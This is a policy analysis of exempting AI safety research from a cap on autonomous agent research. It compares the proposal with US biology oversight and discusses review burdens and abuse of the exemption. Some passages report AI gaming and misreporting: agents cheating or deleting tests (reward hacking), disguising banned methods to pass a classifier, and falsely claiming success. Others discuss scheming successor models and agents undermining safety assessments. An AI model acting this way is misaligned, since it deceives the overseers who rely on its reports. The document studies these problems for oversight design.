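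| Making agents better at alignment research | Capped | Limiting the work to tools that help only with alignment |

Agents building a test for deceptive behaviour might write hundreds of scenarios in which a model could gain by lying, such as one where a sales assistant knows about a fault in the product. The test doesn't change the model, and models don't seem to become more honest under pressure just by becoming more capable. The disagreement is about whether a developer should be allowed to train a model on the same scenarios later, since the model might learn to recognise tests rather than to stop lying. It seems enough to treat that training as a new project with its own declaration, though a cautious panel would forbid it from the start.

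**Refusal training** teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, such as help with a weapon, and gives it no new abilities. Critics can reply that it lets companies sell more powerful models. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that an Anthropic executive said the company was comfortable releasing Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, in June 2026 because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". This is a weak reason to cap the project, because an autonomy cap limits research rather than sales. A stronger reason is that the same team will also want to stop the model from refusing harmless questions, which is ordinary product work. A panel could check whether the agents have to improve the model's score on refusing harmful requests or its score on answering harmless ones.

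To train a classifier that monitors agents, the developer needs thousands of records of agents misbehaving, labeled with what went wrong. Those records would also be useful for training more reliable agents. People who trust the developer would let it keep the two uses separate on its own, while others would make that separation a condition of the exemption.

Few people would dispute that **removing hazardous knowledge** from a model is safety research, but they might disagree about whether agents should do it. To check that a model no longer knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, agents may have to write detailed questions and answers on that subject. A regulator should control this material whether people or agents produce it, so the danger is a reason for tight security rather than for counting the project towards the cap.

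**Reward hacking** means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a model told to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. A model that learns to cheat in training may cheat elsewhere, so preventing reward hacking is safety work. But training tasks that a model can't cheat on also teach it to program better. The panel could let agents develop fixes on copies of the tasks and on small models, but count any repairs they make to the next flagship model's tasks towards the cap. The safety team would object that a fix does little good until the company applies it to the models people use. People could make those repairs instead, but if there are thousands of tasks, that could take months.

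Suppose an interpretability tool meant to find hidden goals shows that a tenth of a model's computation hardly affects its answers. If the company removes that part, the same chips can produce about 11% more answers. The panel could exempt the tool on the condition that any follow-up work that uses the finding to train or run models more efficiently counts toward the cap. Some people would say this condition is unenforceable, because an engineer who has seen the result can't ignore it. Others would say the waste was easy to find anyway, in which case the condition would do little harm or good.

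For **honesty and calibration** projects, the choice of measure matters most, because the usual calibration score also rewards accuracy. The panel could require the team to report calibration error separately and to keep accuracy at about the declared level. The classification could still be disputed, because an agent that knows when it is unsure will check its work at the right moments, and may finish more long jobs without answering any more exam questions correctly. To detect this, the panel would also have to test the model on long jobs. Someone who thinks honest, well-calibrated agents are one of the main goals of alignment might accept the project despite that gain.

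### Making agents better at alignment research

This is the hardest case because alignment researchers and capabilities researchers need many of the same skills. Both have to choose a promising idea, design a fair experiment, notice a misleading result and know when to start again. When Kirgis and colleagues asked agents to write two research papers, the agents did badly at some of these things. Training that fixed these weaknesses would help agents do research on any subject.

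Supporters of an exemption can argue that this project matters more than the other seven. An exemption has limited value if agents can only do safety research that a program can score, and better research judgement would increase that value. Supporters can also argue that the cap itself limits the harm. In the earlier example of a laboratory with assumed numbers, agents work ten times as fast as people and do 30% of capabilities work and 80% of exempt safety work. If training made the agents twenty times as fast as people, safety output would rise by 17%, but capabilities output would rise by only 2%, because people would still be doing the other 70% of that work.

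That calculation leaves out the help agents give on tasks that people direct. METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly use AI this way, and a cap on agent-led work doesn't restrict such use. Better agents would therefore speed up both kinds of research. The skills would also outlast the cap, so if it ended after two years, the company would have a much better automated capabilities researcher than without the exemption.

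Opponents might add that this project has AI systems improve the systems that do AI research, which is the process the cap exists to slow. Capping general research training therefore seems right by default. The panel could still conditionally exempt narrower work, such as a searchable library of failed alignment experiments or practice in designing tests for deception.

To tell whether a project makes agents better at alignment research specifically or at AI research in general, the panel could test them before and after the project on matched sets of alignment problems and problems about making training cheaper. If their score rises by ten points on the alignment problems and nine on the training problems, the project has made them better researchers in general. If the training score rises by only one point, there is a good case for an exemption. Somebody would have to build the problem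 sets first, and they would be hard to match fairly.

### The rules for biology

American rules for dual-use biology research began in 2012, the year researchers published two experiments that enabled bird flu to spread between mammals. The government added rules for universities in 2014, and in 2017 it added a framework for pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules into one system that covered more research. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

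The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, the order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. They took more than 14 months, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 rules on 20 July 2026.

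| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens and toxins covered | A list for the lower category; any potential pandemic pathogen for the higher one | Any biological agent or toxin |
| Experiments covered | Nine kinds of result for the lower category, four for the higher | Seven kinds of result, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment |
| Who judges first | The lead researcher | The lead researcher, in a written statement |
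| Who reviews | A committee at the institution and the funding agency, plus a department panel for the higher category | A committee at the institution, the funding agency and a single federal review body |
| What can go ahead | Research whose benefits justify its risks, with an approved safety plan | Borderline research after review; no federal money for research that meets the definition of dangerous |

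The 2024 policy listed all pathogens in the highest of four risk groups and most of those in the second-highest. The 2026 policy replaced the list with a judgment of each experiment's risk. If research unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The federal review body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, and the policy describes no way to appeal.

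The new system is still being built. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, but it is unclear whether they met these deadlines. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. The National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until the guidance and the review body were in place.

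### Inconsistent review

The 2017 framework required extra review of research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the health department had no standard for interpreting that phrase, so it couldn't be sure it was reviewing every proposal it should. By then the department had reviewed only three proposals in about five years, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the system, reports that the department's panel allowed almost all the experiments it reviewed. The small number of reviews could mean that such research is rare, or that agencies failed to recognise it.

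The 2024 policy defined the phrase to cover results that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", but not results that were technically possible and highly unlikely. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, report on a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and others. Participants still called the policy ambiguous and worried that institutions would apply it differently. The policy never took effect, so these were predictions from an invited group.

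The executive order led to a disagreement over which projects to list. NIH asked staff at its infectious disease institute to list projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. They made a list, then removed projects they judged didn't qualify. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list, according to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. NIH called the staff's judgement inappropriate. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis grants and reported that a letter from Memoli flagged another 172 grants of various kinds. NIH held that any project that might qualify should be paused first and assessed later, so the dispute was partly about what to do in doubtful cases.

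This evidence doesn't measure how often two reviewers would disagree about the same proposal, but the problem seems to have persisted through several policy rewrites. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) notes that the health department had still not adopted the standard terms that GAO recommended in 2023. ASPR's summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), describes the earlier policies as "complex and subjective" and the new one as a single, clear standard. But the new policy bans funding for research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous result, only requires review of research that "could potentially" have one, and doesn't define a substantial risk.

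### Where the comparison fails

An AI regulator could copy the biology rules' signed statement, their duty to stop and report, and their practice of judging research by its possible results as well as its purpose. Other parts of those rules don't transfer.

A virus that spreads more easily is dangerous in itself, and few laboratories would make one except to study it. AI companies, however, are trying to build more capable models, and capabilities usually grow by small steps. A panel can't treat every gain as a warning sign, so it has to decide how large a gain has to be to matter. AI also has no good equivalent of a pathogen list. A regulator could list the most capable models and review only projects that use them, but methods that agents develop on small models can also work on larger ones, as Anthropic's August experiment showed.

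Biologists and AI developers also have opposite incentives when they classify projects. Most biology research falls outside the rules, and a scientist avoids extra review by stating that a project isn't dangerous. The federal review body may audit up to a quarter of those statements each year. An autonomy cap would cover most AI research, and a developer would avoid the cap by stating that a project is safety research. An AI auditor would therefore have to concentrate on claims that a project qualifies as safety research.

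Biology reviews are also too slow. Anthropic's agents had at most 48 hours to search for each repair, so a 90-day review would take about 45 times as long as the search. Reviewing a whole programme of similar experiments at once would help, but the agents may change direction partway through.

The American biology rules also work mainly through federal funding, and institutions without it are only "strongly encouraged" to follow them. Frontier AI companies depend mostly on private money, so a cap on their research would need its own legal basis and penalties. The 2026 policy leaves purely computational biology mostly unregulated, even when researchers use software to design new biological agents. AI research is almost entirely computational, so biology offers little experience with the kind of work an AI panel would review.

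### Classification by machine

Companies may have far too many agent tasks for people to classify one by one, and Anthropic has already tried using software to sort requests for help with AI research. When it released Fable 5, it disclosed in a 319-page safety document that the model would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling the user. AI researchers criticised this. Anthropic apologised and, the day after the release, said it would make the switch visible, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, and developers using Fable 5 through its API would also see a reason.

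The software looked for work on frontier language models without separating safety research from capabilities research. Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting that work. Its terms of service forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones, and it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips and software. An alignment researcher at a rival company might have had a request downgraded for either reason.

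The reported complaints were about secrecy and slowing other people's research, rather than particular mistakes. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work, while everyone else kept access. Anthropic said the restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work", but no error rate seems to be public. The original design would also have hidden errors, because a user who got a poor answer couldn't know that the software had misjudged the request.

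A company classifying its own agents' work would have the advantage of seeing the whole project instead of a single request, and of knowing who was asking. But when most of the work is honest, even a fairly accurate classifier will flag many legitimate tasks. Suppose a developer claims an exemption for 1,000 tasks, and 100 of them are really capabilities work. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 180 tasks. Half of them would be real safety research, and 10 capabilities tasks would get through.

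This could work as a first check if people reviewed the 180 flagged tasks, but it would be a poor way to make final decisions. Agents might learn to describe their work in ways that the classifier accepts, much as a few tried to disguise banned methods in Anthropic's August experiment. A developer that builds its own classifier can also choose which mistakes the classifier makes, so the regulator should set the acceptable error rates and test the classifier on tasks the regulator has classified itself.

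### The First Amendment

American developers might challenge any of this in court. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that "classifying" AI research would probably conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They mean making research secret, as the government does with nuclear weapons research, rather than sorting it into safety and capabilities. Mark did most of the analysis, and MIRI, where Scher works, describes it as a starting point on a subject outside its own expertise.

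They argue that the First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order not to publish is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To justify one on national security grounds, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to do this in 1971, when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War.

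In 1979 the US government won a court order that stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. But it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Mark and Scher doubt that the government could meet the same standard for AI, because there was hard evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, while the worst harms from AI are still speculative.

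An autonomy cap avoids most of this problem. It limits how much research AI agents do, but people can still investigate the same questions, discuss them and publish the results. Mark and Scher note that courts have often upheld rules about what software does, even when they accepted that the code was partly speech. Such a rule usually faces a milder test, under which it must be substantially related to an important government interest.

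A developer could reply that agents are tools its researchers use to express themselves. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect text that a person produces with a language model. But that protection rests on the person's intention to communicate, and an experiment that an agent chose, ran and wrote up alone seems to involve little such intention. An autonomy cap applies to the research with the least human direction, which is probably the hardest to defend as anyone's speech.

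The exemption could cause more legal trouble than the cap. A cap on all agent-led research applies regardless of subject, but a rule that exempts safety research depends partly on what the research is about. If a court treated the rule as a content-based restriction on speech, the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That is difficult but possible. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, even though the government hadn't shown that those groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States. Sorting projects by their measured effect on models, rather than by topic, would make the rule look more like a limit on what software does.

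The wording of an exemption's conditions can determine whether they restrict speech or conduct. If a panel exempts the interpretability tool but forbids the company to publish what it found about wasted computation, the panel creates the prior restraint that the cap avoided. If the panel only forbids the company to use the finding in training, it restricts conduct. A requirement to publish might face the objection that the government is forcing a company to speak.

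If a court treated the panel's decisions as licences for speech, Mark and Scher say the system would need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a government that bears the burden of justifying each refusal. The ten-day deadline meets the need for prompt decisions, and the appeal would have to go to a court. Capping a project whenever the panel is in doubt doesn't meet these requirements, because the developer then has to prove that its work is safety research. A drafter who expected a court to reject that rule could instead exempt doubtful projects with conditions, but would then depend on enforcing the conditions.

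## Deciding how much autonomy exempt research may have

An exemption determines whether a safety project counts towards the autonomy cap, but not who directs the agents working on it. A regulator could let a developer run as many safety experiments as it likes and still require people to choose the questions and check the conclusions.

One reason to limit the autonomy of exempt research is that developers use the findings of safety research to decide whether their next model is safe. A mistake in ordinary engineering usually makes a program crash or run slowly until somebody fixes it. But if an agent wrongly concludes that a test for deception works, the developer may use the test on several generations of models, and deceptive ones will look safe. A misaligned agent could also undermine safety research on purpose, but honest mistakes are enough to cause this problem.

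### How a confident assessment can be wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading plan for aligning superintelligence, in which each generation of AI agents does safety research on the next. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

In their description, many copies of the current model, Agent N, work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which includes an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The plan requires that the first agent isn't scheming and that each new agent is only slightly more capable than the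 last. An error in one assessment can affect all the later ones, because the wrongly trusted agent then helps to do the research.

The researchers might fail to find a way to align Agent N+1, but then they would know not to deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues worry more that everyone will believe the research has succeeded when it hasn't.

Tasks can be crisp, meaning that experts reliably agree on the right answer, or fuzzy, meaning that they lack clear criteria. Checking a mathematical proof is crisp. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define what a bus looks like. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, and an agent that learns such a task from people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

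A safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind. Researchers have to judge what an experiment shows about a model's alignment. They can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. They also have to combine evidence from many studies that may share the same weakness.

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N that all suggest Agent N+1 is safe but rely on the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate with assumed numbers, suppose an assessor starts with even odds that Agent N+1 is scheming, and each paper halves those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability of scheming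 remains 50%. The overall probability is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%. An assessor who treated the papers as independent would underestimate the probability of scheming about a hundredfold, even if Agent N ran every experiment correctly.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents. Copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots. They produce more papers than people can read carefully, and some of their mistakes don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might give a test file a name from which the model can tell it is being tested. Eventually, agents might defend their conclusions with arguments that people can't follow.

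Scientists have also believed wrong theories for long periods. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a wrong theory this way, because the first clear evidence against it could be a catastrophe.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and the evidence about current agents only partly supports it. When researchers gave models impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. These results show that agents misreport work that is too hard for them, but they don't show that careful reviewers fail to notice.

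Bowkis and colleagues don't propose abandoning automated alignment research, but they want agents to become reliable at the tasks people supervise badly. They see two ways to do this. The first is to train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, but measuring whether it did requires judging the harder task. The second is scalable oversight, which breaks a hard judgement into easier ones, but existing methods don't have a good way to combine those judgements when their uncertainties are related.

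They suggest testing both approaches on questions with known answers, such as research finished after a model's training data ends, or problems that only an expert can judge. They also suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which would leave people much less to read. A separate agent would try to predict the original findings from the condensed version.

### Which safety tasks have checkable answers

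The main reply is that much safety work can be judged without relying on anyone's opinion of the output. Chen and colleagues, whose agents repaired ten known faults, answer Bowkis and colleagues directly. They consider such repairs comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance show whether a repair worked. They exclude scalable oversight and finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, because people can't easily check the answers to either.

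Other safety tasks have similarly checkable answers. Agents can rerun a published experiment and compare the results, or test a monitor on records that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. They can speed up safety software and check that it still passes the same tests. Researchers can also check the results of training a strong model with a weak teacher when they already know the correct answers.

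It is much harder to check whether a set of tests covers the failures that matter, whether a method that works on small models will work on a far more capable one, or whether the evidence justifies deploying a model. A benchmark can show that a model lies less in the situations it tests, but somebody still has to decide how far that result applies to other situations.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about the tasks in between. He thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, which is harder to evaluate than work with a single score but which people have a good record of evaluating. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, because people check it mainly by thinking about it. But he thinks automating the experimental work would help a great deal with automating the rest.

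*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* raises an objection to this. A capabilities researcher can train a model, measure its performance and try again, but an alignment researcher has no equally safe way to test a superintelligence. Both sides agree that people can evaluate many individual experiments, but they disagree about how far a record of good experiments justifies trusting a system that nobody can safely test in full.

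An exemption can account for this without settling the disagreement. Agents could work almost alone on a task if people had fixed the measure of success in advance, the developer hid some of the tests from the agents, and a mistake would do little harm before someone found it. Tasks that didn't meet these conditions could still be exempt from the cap but would need more human direction.

### What people must understand and approve

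Clymer and colleagues ask developers to understand the safety-critical details of how they make their models, by which they mean more than knowing the facts. For example, a manager might know that a model passed 40 tests without understanding what those tests could miss. Developers also shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling justification for trusting those systems. In a sequence of agents, much of that justification would come from the previous safety assessment, so an error in one assessment could weaken the next.

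They want developers to do this by the time agents automate most internal research. Their test is whether a developer would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. An exemption could bring safety research to that point before the rest of the company. In the earlier example, which uses assumed numbers, giving up the agents under a 30% cap would reduce capabilities output by 27%, while losing half the people would reduce it by 49%. With agents doing 80% of the exempt safety work, giving them up would reduce safety output by 72%, while losing half the people would reduce it by 42%. The researchers responsible for judging the company's models would depend more on agents than anyone else at the company.

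Clymer and colleagues set a later deadline for reporting catastrophic risks to governments, which is the point when agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. But exempt research would include agents testing models for dangerous abilities, and those agents might be the first to find such a risk. A rule could require them to report it immediately to a named person, who would decide what to tell the government.

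These recommendations reflect general agreement at one workshop rather than evidence about which measures work. They also leave open what counts as meaningful human approval, which the 2024 red line required. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research make this more concrete in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Companies would list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model internally. They would then give the people making those decisions some deliberately flawed proposals and count how many they reject. An approver who rejected two out of 20 flawed proposals would be approving almost everything, even if the company's policy required meaningful approval.

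A regulator could also require that an approver name the findings behind a decision, explain them without an AI system's help, and have enough time and authority to refuse.

Human approval doesn't guarantee sound judgement. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Requiring people to sign safety assessments therefore works better if outsiders can also examine the evidence.

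### The stages of a project

The five stages of a typical safety project need different amounts of human direction.

| Stage | What agents may do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Lead, within a fixed budget | Failures are usually visible, and people can repeat the experiment |
| Writing code | Lead, except for the code that measures safety | Tests catch many errors, but a faulty measure can mislead everyone who uses it |
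| Choosing the question | Propose questions for people to choose from | A question nobody asks leaves a gap that the results won't reveal |
| Interpreting results | Draft an analysis, or lead if people fixed the measure beforehand | A plausible but wrong conclusion may look the same as a right one |
| Signing the safety judgement | Gather evidence and point out weaknesses | An error affects the next model and everyone who relies on it |

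The evidence for letting agents lead is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and uses fixed checks to test whether the program still works. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

This is a good reason to let agents write code and run experiments, though a person should approve an unusually large run. But Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A bug in the code that scores models for safety could be worse than a website failure because the results would still look normal, so a person should check that code line by line.

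Agents are getting better at choosing what to try next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done. Another model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had done badly, this doesn't show that models usually choose better than people. The test also covered only the next step in an investigation, while the first stage of a safety project includes deciding which dangers to investigate. An agent could choose among ways to reduce a known fault, since human guidance didn't help agents much with that in Anthropic's August experiment, but people should decide which faults deserve attention.

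Interpretation is the hardest stage to classify. If people chose the tests before the project, an agent can report that a repair closed 60% of the gap. People should still decide whether the repair makes a model safe enough to deploy, and an agent shouldn't be able to slip that judgement into its report unnoticed. The developer could have agents state their method and what result would count as a failure before they run the experiment, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

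Supporters of a generous exemption can object that leaving some steps to people will slow down the whole project. Suppose that, without agents, choosing the question takes 5% of the time, writing code 40%, running experiments 25%, interpreting results 25% and the final judgement 5%. If agents do only the coding and experiments, ten times as fast as people, the project takes 35% + 6.5%, or 41.5%, of the original time. The laboratory gets 2.4 times as much done, compared with 3.6 times if agents do 80% of the work. This is a substantial loss, though it would be smaller if agents drafted the analysis and people only checked it.

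The final judgement would still be worth leaving to people even if they made it no better than agents, because somebody has to be responsible for deploying the model and able to refuse. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior staff still make these decisions at the leading companies.

### Hours of review

Some researchers expect much larger speed-ups. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a US government project in which AI makes research 30 times as fast. She estimates that keeping pace could take at least 30 times as many hours of human review. At that speed, agents would also do at least 97% of the original work, so people would do little except direct and review it.

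Suppose a safety team without agents produces 20 results a week, and a careful review of each takes four hours. The team needs 80 hours of review a week, or two full-time reviewers. Now suppose that with agents it produces 600 results a week. If 2.4% of them contain a serious error, about 14 results will be wrong each week. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, and the rate of honest mistakes could be much higher.

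| Review rule | Hours a week | Full-time reviewers | Errors missed if reviewers catch all they see | Errors missed if they catch three in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result | 2,400 | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| One result in ten | 240 | 6 | 13 | 13 |
| The original two reviewers | 80 | 2 | 14 | 14 |

If *s* is the share of results that people review and *d* is the share of errors they recognise, the share of errors they miss is 1 − *sd*. A random check of one result in ten misses at least 90% of errors, whatever the error rate. But it can reveal a repeated mistake, which reviewers can then look for in the other results. If the same recognisable bug affects 30 results, there is a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If reviewers can't recognise an error, *d* is zero and reading all 600 results doesn't help. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of error.

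Reviewers could concentrate on the results that affect a decision. Suppose a safety assessment relies on ten of the 600 results and errors are independent. With no review, there is a 22% chance that at least one of the ten is wrong. Checking a random tenth of the 600 takes 240 hours and only reduces this to 20%. Reading just those ten takes 40 hours and would remove every error in them that reviewers can recognise. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent chooses the ten, people are trusting its judgement of what matters, so a person should also look at some of the evidence it left out.

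Real companies review far less than one result in ten. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, so the roughly 50 that go to a person are one in a million or fewer. A transcript records an agent's activity rather than a finished result, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that companies would have to change a great deal. Companies also face commercial pressure to review less. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for people.

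Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a hard limit on how much AI may speed up research, so that human oversight can keep up. For exempt safety research, the regulator could instead let output grow only as fast as the developer's capacity to review it. In the example above, a developer that reviewed every result would need 20 reviewers to produce ten times as much as before. It could produce more by hiring reviewers or by making results easier to check, both of which are useful for a safety team.

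### Keeping reviewers capable

Reviewers also need to keep their skills. Gan and Gan (2026) argue in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a better automated checker can reduce a company's incentive to maintain human skill. In their numerical illustration, replacing a weak checker with a strong one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3%. But the company then stops giving its staff routine practice, and when the strong checker first fails, the staff detect only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% when the weak one fails.

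Those figures come from a model, but a study of colonoscopy found something similar. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors find potentially cancerous growths, doctors found them in 22.4% of procedures done without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so the decline may have had other causes, such as a change in patients.

Some industries already require people to keep practising. An American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and an airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A regulator could require anyone who approves safety findings to do some safety research without agents every quarter, and to take regular tests of whether they can find known errors.

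Training people after a problem appears would be too late. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill in each period, an organisation must start with 37% more skill than the minimum it needs. Unlike a full exemption, a higher cap for safety research would keep some practice in people's ordinary work, though they would need to do part of the tasks themselves and not only direct them.

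## Detecting and closing loopholes

A reviewer can check every result of a safety project and still miss that the project should not have been exempt. In the example laboratory, a unit of work produces 3.57 units of output if it counts as safety research and 1.37 if it counts as capabilities research. A developer therefore has a strong reason to move work into the exempt category, or to get as much commercial value as possible from work that is already exempt.

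### Four abuses and their traces

**Relabelling** means changing a project's description without changing the work, as when a developer reclassifies training agents for longer programming jobs as reliability research. The new declaration would look plausible on its own, but older records would show the same people working on the same code to improve the same score as before the rule. Auditors therefore need a list of the developer's projects for at least the year before the exemption, with the staff, code and computing power of each. If the number of safety tasks jumps in the first quarter of the exemption and the number of capabilities tasks falls by about as much, auditors can check the new safety tasks for relabelling.

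**Bundling** puts capabilities work inside a real safety project. Researchers testing whether a monitor catches sabotage need a model to monitor, and they might claim they have to train a better one first. An auditor would see an experiment that uses far more computing power than its question requires, or work that contributes nothing to the safety findings. For an auditor to check this, the developer would have to keep the experiment plans written beforehand, a record of the computing power each run used, and a note of which finding each run supports.

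**Reuse** of an honest safety project's outputs can create a loophole after the project has finished. Suppose agents build 5,000 training tasks that a model can't cheat on, to study reward hacking, and the capabilities team later trains the next flagship model on them. An audit of the safety project would find nothing wrong, so the auditor has to start from the new model and work backwards. That requires a register of the code and data that exempt agents produced, and a list of what went into every large training run. Ideas are harder to trace, because an engineer can apply a remembered finding without leaving a record.

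**Moving staff** can exploit the exemption without any false statements and perhaps without breaking any rules. Agents take over the safety projects, and the people who ran them transfer to capabilities teams. The cap is a share of all tasks, so at 30%, every seven extra capabilities tasks that people direct allow agents to lead three more. Each exempt project would pass inspection, so an auditor would notice the change only in monthly staff lists and in counts of how many tasks people direct in each kind of research.

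### What the abuses do to the example laboratory

The laboratory starts with 800 units of capabilities work and 200 of safety work. If it relabels a quarter of the capabilities work as safety research, the remaining 600 units produce 822 units of output under the cap. The relabelled 200 produce 714, because agents may do 80% of that work. Spillover from the real safety research adds another 214. Capabilities output is therefore about 1,750, compared with 1,178 under a cap with no exemption.

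The table applies the same method to the other abuses. For bundling, it assumes the laboratory hides a tenth of its capabilities work in safety projects. For reuse, it assumes deliberate copying doubles the spillover rate from 30% to 60%. For staff moves, it assumes the laboratory produces only as much safety research as it would have without the exemption and transfers everyone it no longer needs.

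| Under a 30% cap | Capabilities output per year | Rise over no exemption | Months until the dangerous capability | Real safety output by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 1,178 | none | 31 | 714 |
| Exemption, honest use | 1,310 | 11% | 28 | 1,674 |
| A quarter of capabilities work relabelled | 1,750 | 49% | 21 | 1,253 |
| A tenth of capabilities work bundled | 1,486 | 26% | 25 | 1,476 |
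| Spillover doubled by reuse | 1,525 | 29% | 24 | 1,439 |
| Staff moved, safety output unchanged | 1,347 | 14% | 27 | 625 |

Relabelling capabilities work as safety research brings the danger forward the most. The cap alone delays the danger by 19 months. Honest use of the exemption reduces that delay to 16 months, and relabelling a quarter of the capabilities work reduces it to 9. Even then, the laboratory does more real safety research before the danger arrives than it would under a cap with no exemption.

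Staff moves cause a comparatively small rise of 14%, but they are the only abuse in the table that leaves less safety research done in time than a cap with no exemption would. They don't require anyone to lie, since a company that considers its safety research sufficient, and has agents that can do it more cheaply, would move staff as a matter of ordinary management.

### Scientific whaling

The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the mid-1980s. But its 1946 convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", decide how many may be killed, and have the meat processed and sold. Japan's last commercial season in the Antarctic was 1986–87. Its research programme there, JARPA, began the following season and killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years.

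In 2005 Japan replaced it with JARPA II and planned to catch about 850 minke whales a season, roughly twice as many as before, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Whalers caught 853 minke whales in the first season and 103 in 2012–13. Over the first eight seasons they killed about 3,600 minke whales, a handful of fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan blamed the shortfall partly on activists who obstructed its ships.

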